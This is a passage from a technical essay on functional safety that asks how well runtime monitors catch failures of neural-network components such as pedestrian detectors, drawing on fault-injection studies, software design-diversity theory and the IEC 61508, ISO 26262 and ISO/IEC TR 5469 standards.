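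Ranger adds only about 0.5 per cent to the computation and didn't reduce any network's accuracy. Correcting out-of-range values also avoids false alarms. In VGG16, fault-free values exceeded the range in 5 of 50,000 cases. If each case were one camera image and the car processed 30 images a second, a monitor that raised an alarm each time would give a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Resetting the values in those cases did no measurable harm.

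Checksums can also catch small errors. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and the chip can check the sum of the results by computing it a second way, from the column sums of the weights. For example, if the weights are 1 and 2 in one row and 3 and 4 in the next, and the inputs are 5 and 6, the results are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a flipped bit turns the 39 into 47, the results add up to 64, which no longer matches. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the designer has to choose how large a difference to tolerate.

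A checksum can flag errors that the network would have masked. Li and colleagues found that two operations in AlexNet masked 84 per cent of faults before the last layer: pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and a function that sets negative values to zero. If a strict check triggered a repeat calculation for every such fault, many of the repeats would be unnecessary. *ReaLM* (2025) adapts checksums to language models with a statistical method intended to protect the models efficiently. Its fault model includes only temporary computation errors, on the grounds that error-correcting codes can handle memory faults and that permanent faults are relatively easy to detect.

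### Language models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so one corrupted token can change everything that follows. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 sets of benchmark tasks. They injected one bit flip per trial and repeated each question ten times, with the fault in a different random location each time. They made the models always choose the most probable token, so that any change in the answer came from the fault.

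The effect of a bit flip depended heavily on timing. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent when the flip hit a calculation for the first output token, which largely determines the answer, but did not change when the flip came later. In programming tasks, where the whole text matters, a flipped weight did more damage than a flipped activation because it stayed wrong for the rest of the run. The largest average drop in those tasks was from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent. A fault-injection campaign that picks moments at random from a long answer would mostly sample the less sensitive ones.

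The effect of a fault also depended on its location. Faults in the early and middle layers had little effect because later layers corrected much of the error, but faults in the last three or four layers consistently reduced accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest adding checksums only to the more vulnerable operations, and generating the first token twice to compare the results.

Faults had almost no effect on some tasks because the models were already bad at them. In a test with low-resource languages such as Haitian Creole, the models scored close to random guessing, and a fault cannot lower accuracy much from there. Huang and colleagues conclude that resilience results mean little unless the undamaged model does well. An engineer who injects faults on such a task could mistake a poor model for a robust one.

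### Do bit flips resemble faults in real machines?

A single bit flip is a plausible model of a particle strike. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which multi-bit errors spread through programs in much the same way as single-bit errors. The Ares measurements also support using random flips to model failing memory cells. But chips also fail in other ways, and operators of large data centres have found many such cases.

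*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that engineers at Facebook, now Meta, had identified hundreds of processors that produce wrong results without signalling an error. Some of the corruptions were repeatable and came from characteristics of the device rather than from radiation or some other passing disturbance. *SiliFuzz* (2021) presents a system for finding defective processors. The paper distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a design, from electrical defects, which affect only one or a few chips. An electrical defect is a hardware fault, but it can recur under the same conditions, as a systematic failure does.

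In a later paper, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, all writing for Google, report that defective compute chips of all types in data centres escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industrial targets allow. Chips for cars may go through different tests, so the figure does not apply directly to them, but it casts doubt on the assumption in *ReaLM* that permanent faults are easy to detect. Silent data corruption can also bypass error-correcting codes, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

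The difference between transient and repeatable faults matters for coverage because some diagnostics work only if the fault goes away. If a model generates its first token twice on the same chip, a particle strike will probably affect only one run, and comparing the two tokens will reveal it. A repeatable defect can corrupt both runs in the same way, so the tokens match and the comparison misses it. A test campaign that injects only single bit flips would report high coverage for this diagnostic because it leaves out the repeatable defects.

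Repeatable defects can also be more dangerous. If a flipped activation removes a pedestrian's box from one camera image, the detector will probably find her again in the next image, a thirtieth of a second later. A defective multiplier could remove the box from every image in which she appears. Engineers can inject faults like this, but to do so realistically they need to know which operations real defects affect and for which data. Until they know this, a coverage figure from single-bit injection applies to particle strikes and similar disturbances and provides little evidence about defective chips.

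### The fault-free output as the reference

Li and colleagues evaluate a run with an injected fault by comparing its output with that of a fault-free run. When the pedestrian detector misses a person in a long hooded coat, its fault-free output is an empty list of boxes. If engineers inject a fault while the network processes that image, the list will most likely stay empty. They will then record the fault as masked, the best possible outcome, even though the car is about to hit someone. If the fault happened to make the missing box appear, they would record a corruption.

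Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using only images that the undamaged network classifies correctly, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of hardware faults. But VGG16, one of their classifiers, gives the wrong top label for 35 per cent of its validation images even without a hardware fault, and Ranger's 97 per cent does not apply to those errors.

Other researchers compare the output with the correct answer. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, measures a network's accuracy after a transient error instead of its corruption rate. The results then include the network's own mistakes, which engineers subtract as a baseline to find the effect of the fault. In Huang and colleagues' yes-or-no test, the models got 16 per cent of the answers wrong without any hardware fault, and a flip at the most sensitive stage added about 4 points, which is the measured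 effect of the fault.

The reference output can also reflect damage from hardware faults during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) injects faults during language-model training and finds that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. An engineer who later injected faults into such a model during inference would be using the damaged network's output as the fault-free reference.

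In operation, range checks and checksums help no more with the coat example than lockstep cores do. The checksums match because the arithmetic is correct, and the activations may all be within their usual range.

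## Why a monitor's coverage depends on the mix of failures

The same range check has different coverage on chips with different number formats, because the formats produce different errors. Likewise, the coverage of any monitor of a learned component depends on the component's errors, which can change with each round of retraining.

### Coverage as a weighted average

A monitor detects some kinds of failure better than others. Its coverage is therefore an average in which each kind counts in proportion to its rate:

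C = (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here rᵢ is the rate at which dangerous failures of kind i occur, and dᵢ is the share of them that the monitor detects. The failure mix is the relative sizes of the rates, which depend on the component and where people use it.

Suppose the pedestrian detector has two kinds of dangerous failure: flickers (kind A), where it loses a pedestrian it had already found, and complete misses (kind B), where it never finds the pedestrian. The monitor checks for vanishing boxes, which catches 99 per cent of flickers, and cross-checks against lidar, which catches half of the complete misses. The developers then retrain the network on video, which cuts flickers by 90 per cent and leaves complete misses unchanged.

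| Per million km | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flickers (99% detected) | 90 | 9 |
| Complete misses (50% detected) | 10 | 10 |
| All dangerous failures | 100 | 19 |
| Detected failures | 94.1 | 13.91 |
| Undetected failures | 5.9 | 5.09 |
| Coverage | 94.1% | 73.2% |

The monitor's coverage fell by 21 percentage points even though the monitor had not changed. An engineer who kept using the old figure would expect it to miss 5.9 per cent of the 19 remaining failures, or 1.12 per million kilometres. The true number is 4.5 times as high. The detector's failures fell by 81 per cent, but those the monitor missed fell by only 14 per cent, so retraining made the car safer by much less than the detector's record suggests.

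Retraining can also make the car more dangerous. If complete misses had risen from 10 to 12 while flickers fell to 9, the detector would have had 21 failures instead of 100, but 6.09 of them would have gone undetected instead of 5.9. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) did see a monitor's coverage fall from 76 to 57 per cent in simulated driving as the controller improved.

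The mix of failures can change without retraining. In a town where complete misses are three times as common, perhaps because more people wear dark clothes, coverage would be about 87 per cent with the original detector and monitor.

Coverage in this example could fall below 50 per cent, the detection rate for the harder kind of failure, because that rate is itself an average over cases the monitor detects and cases it misses. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse a program and a checker that raises an alarm when the program's output looks wrong. In their model, the checker either always detects or always misses a given wrong output in a given situation, so coverage is between 0 and 1 only when averaged over many such cases. In principle, a new mix of cases could therefore move coverage to any value in that range, though Popov and Strigini consider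 the extremes unlikely.

One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2, with a permitted error of 5 per cent. The checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or exceeds the input by more than a small margin, because a correct sine does neither. If a faulty version of the program always returns 1.5, the checker catches every error, so its coverage is 100 per cent. A version that always returns half the correct sine passes both tests every time, so coverage is zero. The checker's coverage is therefore undefined until someone specifies the program, or at least a population of programs with known frequencies.

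Popov and Strigini describe a case in which coverage measured in testing should also hold in operation. Engineers can expose a computer to a more intense version of the radiation it will meet in service, with the same particle types and spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to think their mix changes, unless a second fault occurs before the system has dealt with the first. This argument rests on the physics of radiation and has no obvious counterpart for the errors a network acquires in training.

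### Why multiplying failure probabilities is unsound

If a detector and its monitor each fail in one situation in a thousand, both fail together as rarely as once in a million situations, the product of the two rates, only if the monitor fails no more often than usual in the situations where the detector fails.

Software engineers studied this question when they began to run two or more versions of a program side by side, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the evidence in *Modelling software design diversity*. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that took the majority answer of three versions were still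 about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some were considerably worse than some single versions.

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why this happens. They defined the difficulty of a situation as the probability that a program picked at random from all those a development process might produce fails in it. Suppose two teams work so independently that, in any particular situation, one program's failure gives no information about the other's. Across situations, the programs will still tend to fail together, because a failure suggests that the situation is hard. The probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty across situations. Multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities leaves out the variance, so it gives too low a figure unless every situation is equally hard.

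Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the result with five situations:

| Situation | How often it occurs | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.0034 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 0.37 per cent of the time, roughly 110 times as often. A second program used to check the first would therefore give the right answer in only 36 per cent of the cases where the first was wrong, although it is right 99.4 per cent of the time overall.

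A model and its monitor usually come from different development processes, so a situation can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. With separate difficulty functions θA and θB for the two channels, and average failure probabilities pA and pB, the result is:

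P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to perform poorly in the same situations. It is negative if one is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then performs better than independent channels would.

Suppose half of all pedestrians appear by day and half at night, and the detector misses 1 per cent by day and 10 per cent at night. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, it misses 5,500. Suppose also that two possible monitors each miss 5.5 per cent of pedestrians overall, and that within the day or the night each monitor's misses are independent of the detector's.

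| Monitor | Misses by day | Misses at night | Pedestrians missed by both | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak at night | 1% | 10% | 505 | 90.8% |
| Weak by day | 10% | 1% | 100 | 98.2% |

Multiplication predicts about 300 joint misses for either monitor. The monitors would look equally good if tested alone, but when paired with this detector, one leaves five times as many pedestrians unprotected as the other.

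Popov and Strigini find the same covariance problem in a common way of estimating coverage. Engineers divide the operating conditions into classes, measure coverage in each and weight the results by how often each class occurs. Here, day and night are equally common, so this method gives 94.5 per cent for both monitors. But coverage is the share of failures a monitor catches, and ten elevenths of the detector's failures happen at night, so the estimate is too high for the monitor that is weak at night and too low for the other. Since the engineers do not know the sign of the covariance in advance, they cannot treat the estimate as a cautious bound.

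Measuring the covariance directly would require the difficulty functions. Littlewood and colleagues think these probably can't be estimated in practice for ordinary software, because that would take many independently written programs. Neural networks might be easier, since a developer can train the same design a hundred times from different random starting points and count how many of the networks miss each pedestrian. But this would measure difficulty only for the situations in the developer's images, and only for that one training process.

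### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplication is sound in a special case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes this case from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults, though a regulator would want to allow for some doubt.

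Littlewood and Rushby express this doubt as a probability of imperfection, pB, which is the probability that there is at least one situation in which the simple channel B fails. It differs from the probability that B fails in a randomly chosen situation. If pA is the probability that the complex channel A fails in such a situation, their argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it never fails if B is perfect.
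2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a fixed property of B, the same in every situation, so it gives no information about whether A will fail in this one.
5. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most pA × pB.

The calculation no longer depends on which situations are hard for B, because the pessimistic second step gives an imperfect B no credit in any of them.

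For a monitor that watches a continuously operating component, the same reasoning gives a bound on the rate of undetected failures:

undetected rate ≤ M + F × P

F is the component's failure rate, P is the monitor's probability of imperfection, and M is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms the two share, such as a common sensor. Suppose F is 100 dangerous failures per million kilometres and P is 0.001, a value that Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible for a simple monitor. Apart from M, the expected number of undetected failures is then at most F × P, or 0.1 per million kilometres. Expected coverage is therefore at least 99.9 per cent whatever the mix of failures, and this bound would still hold after any amount of retraining.

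However, the percentage here means that there is at most one chance in a thousand that the monitor has a flaw, not, as it usually would, that the monitor misses one failure in a thousand. A monitor with a flaw might miss a great many failures, and every car in a fleet would have the same flaw.

The result also depends on demanding assumptions. The monitor has to check the right safety property. The evidence for perfection has to be strong enough to support a small P, and Littlewood and Rushby look for it in extreme simplicity, mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, or preferably both. They regard values of P between 0.01 and 0.0001 as credible. If the final tests reveal even one failure, the claim no longer holds and the developers must replace the channel. The analysis leaves out hardware breakdowns, which Littlewood and Rushby consider small and well understood compared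 with design faults.

A monitor that is itself a neural network cannot meet these conditions. An autoencoder or an uncertainty estimate will miss some failures in any reasonably large test, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound then becomes M + F, which includes no reduction for the failures the monitor catches. The monitor may still catch most failures, but its developers have to demonstrate this by measurement, and the result depends on the mix of failures. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise limits the product rule to special cases in which one channel is so simple that it might be perfect.

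A simple monitor could brake the car whenever the lidar returns a certain number of points from inside the stopping distance. This would take a few dozen lines of code, and a team could prove them correct, but the monitor could still miss a pedestrian. A dark coat may reflect too little light, and a small child may return too few points. Littlewood and Rushby anticipate this problem. How well a monitored property matches the event it stands for varies between situations, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability, not of possible perfection.

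Suppose the code has a 0.001 probability of imperfection and the rule, correctly executed, misses 5 per cent of the detector's 100 failures. The rule then leaves about 5 failures undetected, while possible bugs add an expected 0.1 at most. The proof has therefore dealt with the smaller source of missed failures, and the 5 per cent is again an average that depends on the mix of failures.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 flight on which a mismatch of this kind had serious consequences. A monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a data bus fault. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor's software, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

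The possibly-perfect result therefore fits monitors whose safety property is a quantity they can measure directly. The factory robot that stops for any obstacle nearly meets this condition if its laser is reliable, and a monitor that limits how sharply a learned controller can steer at a given speed might too. A monitor that must recognise pedestrians does not, because no direct measurement determines whether something is a pedestrian.

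### Shared causes

Even a monitor with flawless logic will miss a failure if the same cause disables both the monitor and the component it checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers managed the fuel, with the one judged healthier in control. That computer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The device was nominally an independent monitor, but a mistaken idea of how to judge the fuel computers' health had disabled both the fuel control and the warning.

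Sensors are the most obvious shared cause of failures in a learned component and its monitor. If a pedestrian detector and its monitor both use the forward camera, dirt on the lens can hide a pedestrian from both. Using a lidar for the monitor instead would remove this cause, but not causes such as lorry spray, which impairs both cameras and lidars.

Training a monitor on the same data as the detector can make it better or worse at catching the detector's failures. Suppose the training images include nobody in a long hooded coat. The detector misses people dressed that way, but an autoencoder trained on the same images may reconstruct the coat badly and raise an alarm. Suppose instead that the images include many people in wheelchairs whom the annotators forgot to label. The detector learns to treat them as background, and the autoencoder raises no alarm because they appear often in its training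 data and it reconstructs them well. A second detector trained on the same labels would probably miss them too, even if its architecture were very different.

A monitor's coverage is limited by failures that share a cause with failures of the monitor itself. If 2 of the detector's 100 failures per million kilometres have a cause that also disables the monitor, coverage cannot exceed 98 per cent. If the monitor detects 99 per cent of the other failures, coverage is about 97 per cent. If retraining then reduces those other failures from 98 to 18 but does not reduce the shared-cause failures, coverage falls to about 89 per cent, because the shared-cause failures now make up a tenth of the total.

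For very reliable systems, shared causes can dominate the calculation. British nuclear regulators recommend against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common cause failures. If a complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and a simple one has a 1 in 10,000 probability of imperfection, the product is 1 in 100 million, but the allowance for common causes is a thousand times larger. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to reduce M to a small value for a monitor, since engineers can trace shared sensors and circuits through the design. An omission in the training labels, such as the missing wheelchair users, is harder to trace because it would not appear in a wiring diagram. If the same annotators labelled the test images, it might not appear in the test results either.

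## Whether the standards' coverage ratings apply to machine-learning monitors

Hardware engineers can look up a coverage rating in a table. A comparator between two processor cores, for example, gets a high rating, which stands for 99 per cent. A developer who compares two neural networks in much the same way might hope to use the same rating, because measuring how many of a network's failures a monitor catches takes labelled images, road tests and time.

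There are four possible answers, and an engineer can hold more than one of them. The ratings may not apply, because the standards define them for random hardware failures and a network's errors are systematic. They may apply by analogy, if the monitor resembles a device that a standard already covers. Engineers may be able to use the term "diagnostic coverage" for a figure measured on a stated population of failures. Or the developer may need no figure, because the monitor is itself the safety function and the safety argument does not rely on the network.

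### The case against using the tables

IEC 61508 defines and tabulates diagnostic coverage for hardware failures. The tables in Part 3, which covers software, recommend techniques for each safety integrity level but give no percentages, because the standard treats software failures as systematic. According to a note in the standard, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. Software developers therefore follow practices meant to prevent faults instead of estimating how often faults will cause failures.

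On this reading, monitoring a neural network is a software technique and has no coverage percentage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, supports this reading. One of its annexes reviews whether each software technique in IEC 61508-3 suits AI, and it says diverse monitoring "is possible also for AI technology elements". The monitor can be conventional software or a second AI system with different training, and the annex advises developers to consider diversity in the training data as well as in the software. The annex doesn't estimate how many failures such a monitor would catch. It also applies only to elements that existing standards can handle, and according to TR 5469 a deep learning model is unlikely to be one of them.

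TR 5469 gives no diagnostic coverage figure for any monitor. Its mentions of coverage refer to how much of the input space the tests or data sets include. Its clause on monitors lists four things for developers to consider: which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what the system does after an alarm. These are sensible topics for an evaluation, but the clause sets no threshold. The clause on fault injection recommends evaluating the fraction of failures that lead to safe behaviour, but it deals only with random hardware failures.

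In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) say they believe that the standards currently rule out a design with an explicit probability of failing to meet its safety requirements. A pedestrian detector that misses a known share of pedestrians is such a design. Morikawa and Matsubara have reason to read the standards generously, because their paper proposes ways to use learned components under them.

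This evidence shows what the tables were intended for, but it doesn't show that extending them would be a mistake. That conclusion also requires the claim that a systematic failure can't have a meaningful rate.

### Whether a systematic failure can have a rate

Suppose the detector misses every pedestrian in a long hooded coat. The image then determines whether the detector fails, so an engineer who shows it the same image a thousand times will see it fail every time or never. It therefore seems odd to describe these failures with a failure rate.

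But the car doesn't meet the same image a thousand times. It meets whoever happens to step into the road, and neither the engineer nor the car can predict when the next person in such a coat will appear. The failures therefore occur at unpredictable times even though the network is deterministic. Their rate is the product of two quantities:

failure rate = (rate of encounters) × (share of encounters in which the network fails)

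If the car meets 10,000 pedestrians per million kilometres and one in 500 wears such a coat, the network misses 20 pedestrians over that distance. If the encounters are independent, the gaps between failures follow the same distribution as the gaps between particle strikes on a chip. Eckhardt and Lee relied on this idea when they gave deterministic programs a probability of failing in a randomly chosen situation. In TR 5469's similar approach, engineers treat a trained model as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour.

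This reply seems logically right to me, and hardware failure rates are similar to some extent. They also apply to stated conditions of use, because chips fail more often when hot and particle strikes are more frequent at high altitude.

The differences are practical. A chip maker can measure a failure rate in the laboratory and pass it on to customers, because heat and radiation affect the chip in much the same way in every car. A rate for coat failures holds only for a particular place and season. Retraining can also suddenly remove these failures or add others, whereas chips of the same design fail at roughly the same rate until they wear out.

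A network's failures also tend to come in clusters. Suppose the detector misses ten pedestrians for two seconds each, at 30 images per second, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. An engineer who counts images finds 540 detections in 600 failures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87 to 92 per cent. But images of the same pedestrian are nearly identical. Counting pedestrians instead gives nine detections in ten failures, with an interval of about 60 to 98 per cent.

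A systematic failure can therefore have a rate, and a monitor can have a coverage ratio for such failures. But engineers can't carry the ratio over from one network or town to another, because the mix of failures varies. A table of ratings is useful only if its ratios carry over, so the tables don't apply to a network's errors for this reason, not because the errors are deterministic.

### The dispute over statistical evaluation of software

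Software engineers had this argument long before neural networks became common. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 provides statistics for estimating the reliability of existing software from tests or past use. If a program runs for a long time without a failure, its failure rate is probably low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1,000 FIT, the limit for SIL 2 in continuous operation, engineers need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand cars that each drive 400 hours a year would take seven and a half years to reach that total.

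The method requires that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, that the runs are statistically independent, and that the testers notice every failure. Each condition is hard to meet for a pedestrian detector. Nobody knows the exact distribution of street scenes, successive images resemble each other, and the records may not show that the detector missed a pedestrian who then stepped back onto the pavement.

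Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that statistical techniques could in theory be used for learned software but are controversial for evaluating safety-related software. He doesn't discuss the controversy. For the reasons above, the weakest objection is that deterministic programs can't have failure rates. The objections that input distributions are unknown and that tests would take impractically long are much stronger, and they apply to neural networks at least as much as to ordinary programs.

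Engineers have fewer alternatives to statistics for a neural network than for ordinary code. They can review ordinary code line by line, and the same methods mostly work for symbolic AI, but according to Ladkin the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyze. Rejecting statistics would leave the developers of a learned component with little evidence about how it behaves.

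TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence with reservations. For a given distribution of inputs, engineers can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error but not a hard upper bound, and the calculation assumes that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in service. TR 5469 also suggests including rare, high-impact events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This helps engineers find dangerous errors, but to estimate a monitor's coverage in service from such a test, they have to weight the results by how often each kind of event occurs.

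### Analogies with devices the standards already cover

Morikawa and Matsubara make the most explicit case for analogy. In one of their designs, they treat a network's wrong output like a component failure, although it is a performance limitation under ISO 21448. They also link safety monitors to Category 2 of ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, but do not derive a coverage figure from it.

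A Category 2 system has a single channel that performs the safety function and test equipment that checks the channel at intervals. If the test finds a fault, the equipment stops the machine or gives a warning. The standard requires at least low coverage, and normally requires testing at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function. With tests this frequent, the equipment will probably detect a broken part before anybody depends on it.

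This reasoning assumes that the fault is present when the test runs, as a dead camera or a corrupted weight would be. But if the car tests its detector every minute with a stored picture of a pedestrian, a detector that can't recognise pedestrians in hooded coats will pass every time. The weakness matters only when someone in such a coat steps into the road, and the next test may then come too late. The standard also allows a test at the moment of demand if the machine can still reach a safe state in time. A monitor that checks every live image is closer to this kind of test, but it has no stored answer to compare the output with, so its coverage depends on how well it assesses the scene.

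The other analogy is with sensors. IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery, allows for measurements that vary with the surroundings. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that a learned component varies in a similar way, so engineers can use the same criterion:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that a measurement falls within the safe range, L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour that the system needs the measurement. For SIL 3, the paper gives a required P of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which allows at most one measurement in 40 million to fall outside the safe range. This matches L = 10⁻⁷ and D = 4.

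The paper's example is a network that measures distance with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the required share of measurements has an error of at most about 56 centimetres. An engineer can estimate the standard deviation from a few thousand images, so the method needs little data. But it assumes that errors larger than five standard deviations also follow the normal distribution, and the engineer has no data on errors that large. Suppose that in one image in a million the network misses a person and returns the distance to the wall behind. That is 40 times the permitted share, but a test with 10,000 images has only a 1 per cent chance of including such an image. The sensor analogy is therefore reasonable for small measurement errors but unsafe for missed objects, which are the more dangerous failures.

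Morikawa and Matsubara also consider running three or more learned components side by side. ISO 26262 generally treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely, and they suggest that simultaneous errors by three networks might count as safe too, provided the errors are independent. They also question whether networks can reach error rates as low as those of hardware. Both concerns are justified. Even if their errors were independent, three detectors that each miss 5.5 per cent of pedestrians would all miss the same person about 17 times in 100,000. If each misses 1 per cent by day and 10 per cent at night, and half the pedestrians appear at night, the average is still 5.5 per cent, but all three miss the same person about 50 times in 100,000.

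For redundant networks, TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that they have no common cause failures. It lists several ways to make such failures less likely, including using separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Simulation can reveal shared failures, but even if it reveals none, the networks could still fail together in situations that weren't simulated.

### A measured figure for a stated population

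ISO 26262 allows diagnostics that are not in its tables, so an engineer could report a measured figure. For example, a monitor might have caught 88 of 96 missed pedestrians within the stopping distance, in daylight on city streets, with a particular network version and alarm threshold. This is a ratio of detected to total dangerous failures, so it could reasonably be called diagnostic coverage.

Much of the testing advice in TR 5469 is compatible with this use of the term, although the report does not propose it. For a function that detects people, TR 5469 recommends a large test database, sized according to the target failure rate and the confidence interval. It also describes how to build a fault model, a simplified description of what can go wrong. Engineers list the elements of the system and look for the failure modes of each. They can do this with, for instance, a hazard and operability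 study, which applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "more" to every function. For the pedestrian detector, this could produce "no box", "late box" and "box in the wrong place".

Such a list can be complete at its own level of detail, because every missed pedestrian belongs under "no box". But a monitor may catch most of the missing boxes caused by glare and few of those caused by hooded coats, so an engineer can't work out the coverage of "no box" from the list alone. For machine learning, TR 5469 names four areas that a fault model should consider: the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine-learning and safety life cycles. Flaws can originate in any of these areas, but an engineer who knows this still doesn't know how often each flaw causes a failure on the road.

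A stated population also needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure. Ladkin calls a domain precise if questions about it have definite real-world answers, and vague to the extent that they do not. Whether an object is within 20 metres is a precise question, but whether somebody half hidden behind a van is "a pedestrian in the car's path" is vaguer, and two annotators could disagree about it. If they disagree about 10 of 100 supposed failures, and the monitor caught 85 of the other 90 but none of the disputed ones, its coverage is 85 per cent if the disputed cases count as failures and 94 per cent if they do not.

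The main drawback of keeping the name is that someone may use the figure in the hardware formulas. If a detector has 100 dangerous failures per million kilometres and the car averages 40 km/h, those failures occur over 25,000 hours, which is a rate of 0.004 per hour, or four million FIT. A monitor with 90 per cent coverage leaves 400,000 FIT undetected, while the hardware target for ASIL D is 10 FIT. If an engineer applied the 90 per cent to a chip with 100 FIT instead, the result would be 10 undetected FIT, which would look acceptable but would not account for the detector's errors. The measured ratio is useful, but reports should state the population it was measured on and keep it out of the hardware metrics.

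### Making the monitor the safety function

A developer can also avoid making any safety claim for the network. In the design that Morikawa and Matsubara consider the most applicable of their five, an independent monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL that the network would have had. The network then counts as unrelated to safety and needs only ordinary quality management. The developers have to analyse the monitor and the network for failures with a common cause and for failures that spread from one to the other. After retraining the network, they need only repeat the integration test.

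This arrangement is attractive because engineers already know how to develop a simple monitor to a high SIL. TR 5469 also accommodates it by sorting AI systems into usage levels. Level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, and level A2 covers AI that cannot, such as some diagnostics. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often it has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function.

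The example for level C shows why the coverage problem remains. Each dangerous failure of the detector is a demand on the monitor, and the car is in danger when the monitor fails to respond. At the failure rate above, a demand occurs about once every 250 hours. A lidar rule that misses 5 per cent of the detector's failures would leave 200,000 FIT, which is 200 times the limit for SIL 2. The monitor would have to catch 99.975 per cent of the failures to stay within that limit.

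The SIL limits on dangerous failures apply to random hardware failures, so a reliable lidar and processor could meet them even if the monitor's rule misses one dark coat in twenty. Those misses are a flaw in the monitor's specification, so an engineer could overlook them and still produce a correct hardware calculation. Treating the monitor as the safety function removes the need for a coverage rating in the hardware analysis, but the developers still need to know how often the rule is wrong.

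Engineers can estimate the coverage of some monitors without sampling the network's failures. If a factory robot must stop for any object within two metres, they can test the sensor with objects of different sizes and surfaces, whatever the robot's planning software does. TR 5469 mentions existing safety-sensor standards that define when a person has been detected using measurable quantities, such as how many pixels return a value within a set tolerance. These definitions apply whether or not the sensor's software uses AI.

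A learned monitor can't avoid the problem this way. In one of TR 5469's examples, a warehouse robot uses a neural network to turn camera images into a depth map and stops if the map shows a safety violation. Because the network is part of the safety function, it belongs to level A1, and its developers must show that it performs well enough. Simple limits avoid this difficulty but can be too restrictive. If the limit on a learned controller is very tight, the controller behaves much like the limit, and there is little point in having it.

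Ladkin doubts that the framework of TR 5469 suits learned controllers. His main example is adaptive flight control. After an airliner lost its normal controls in 1989, NASA equipped an MD-11 with a neural network that translated the pilots' ordinary commands into changes in engine thrust and kept learning during flight. TR 5469, as he quotes it, describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. The MD-11's network instead sent its output to the actuators, so any safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators.

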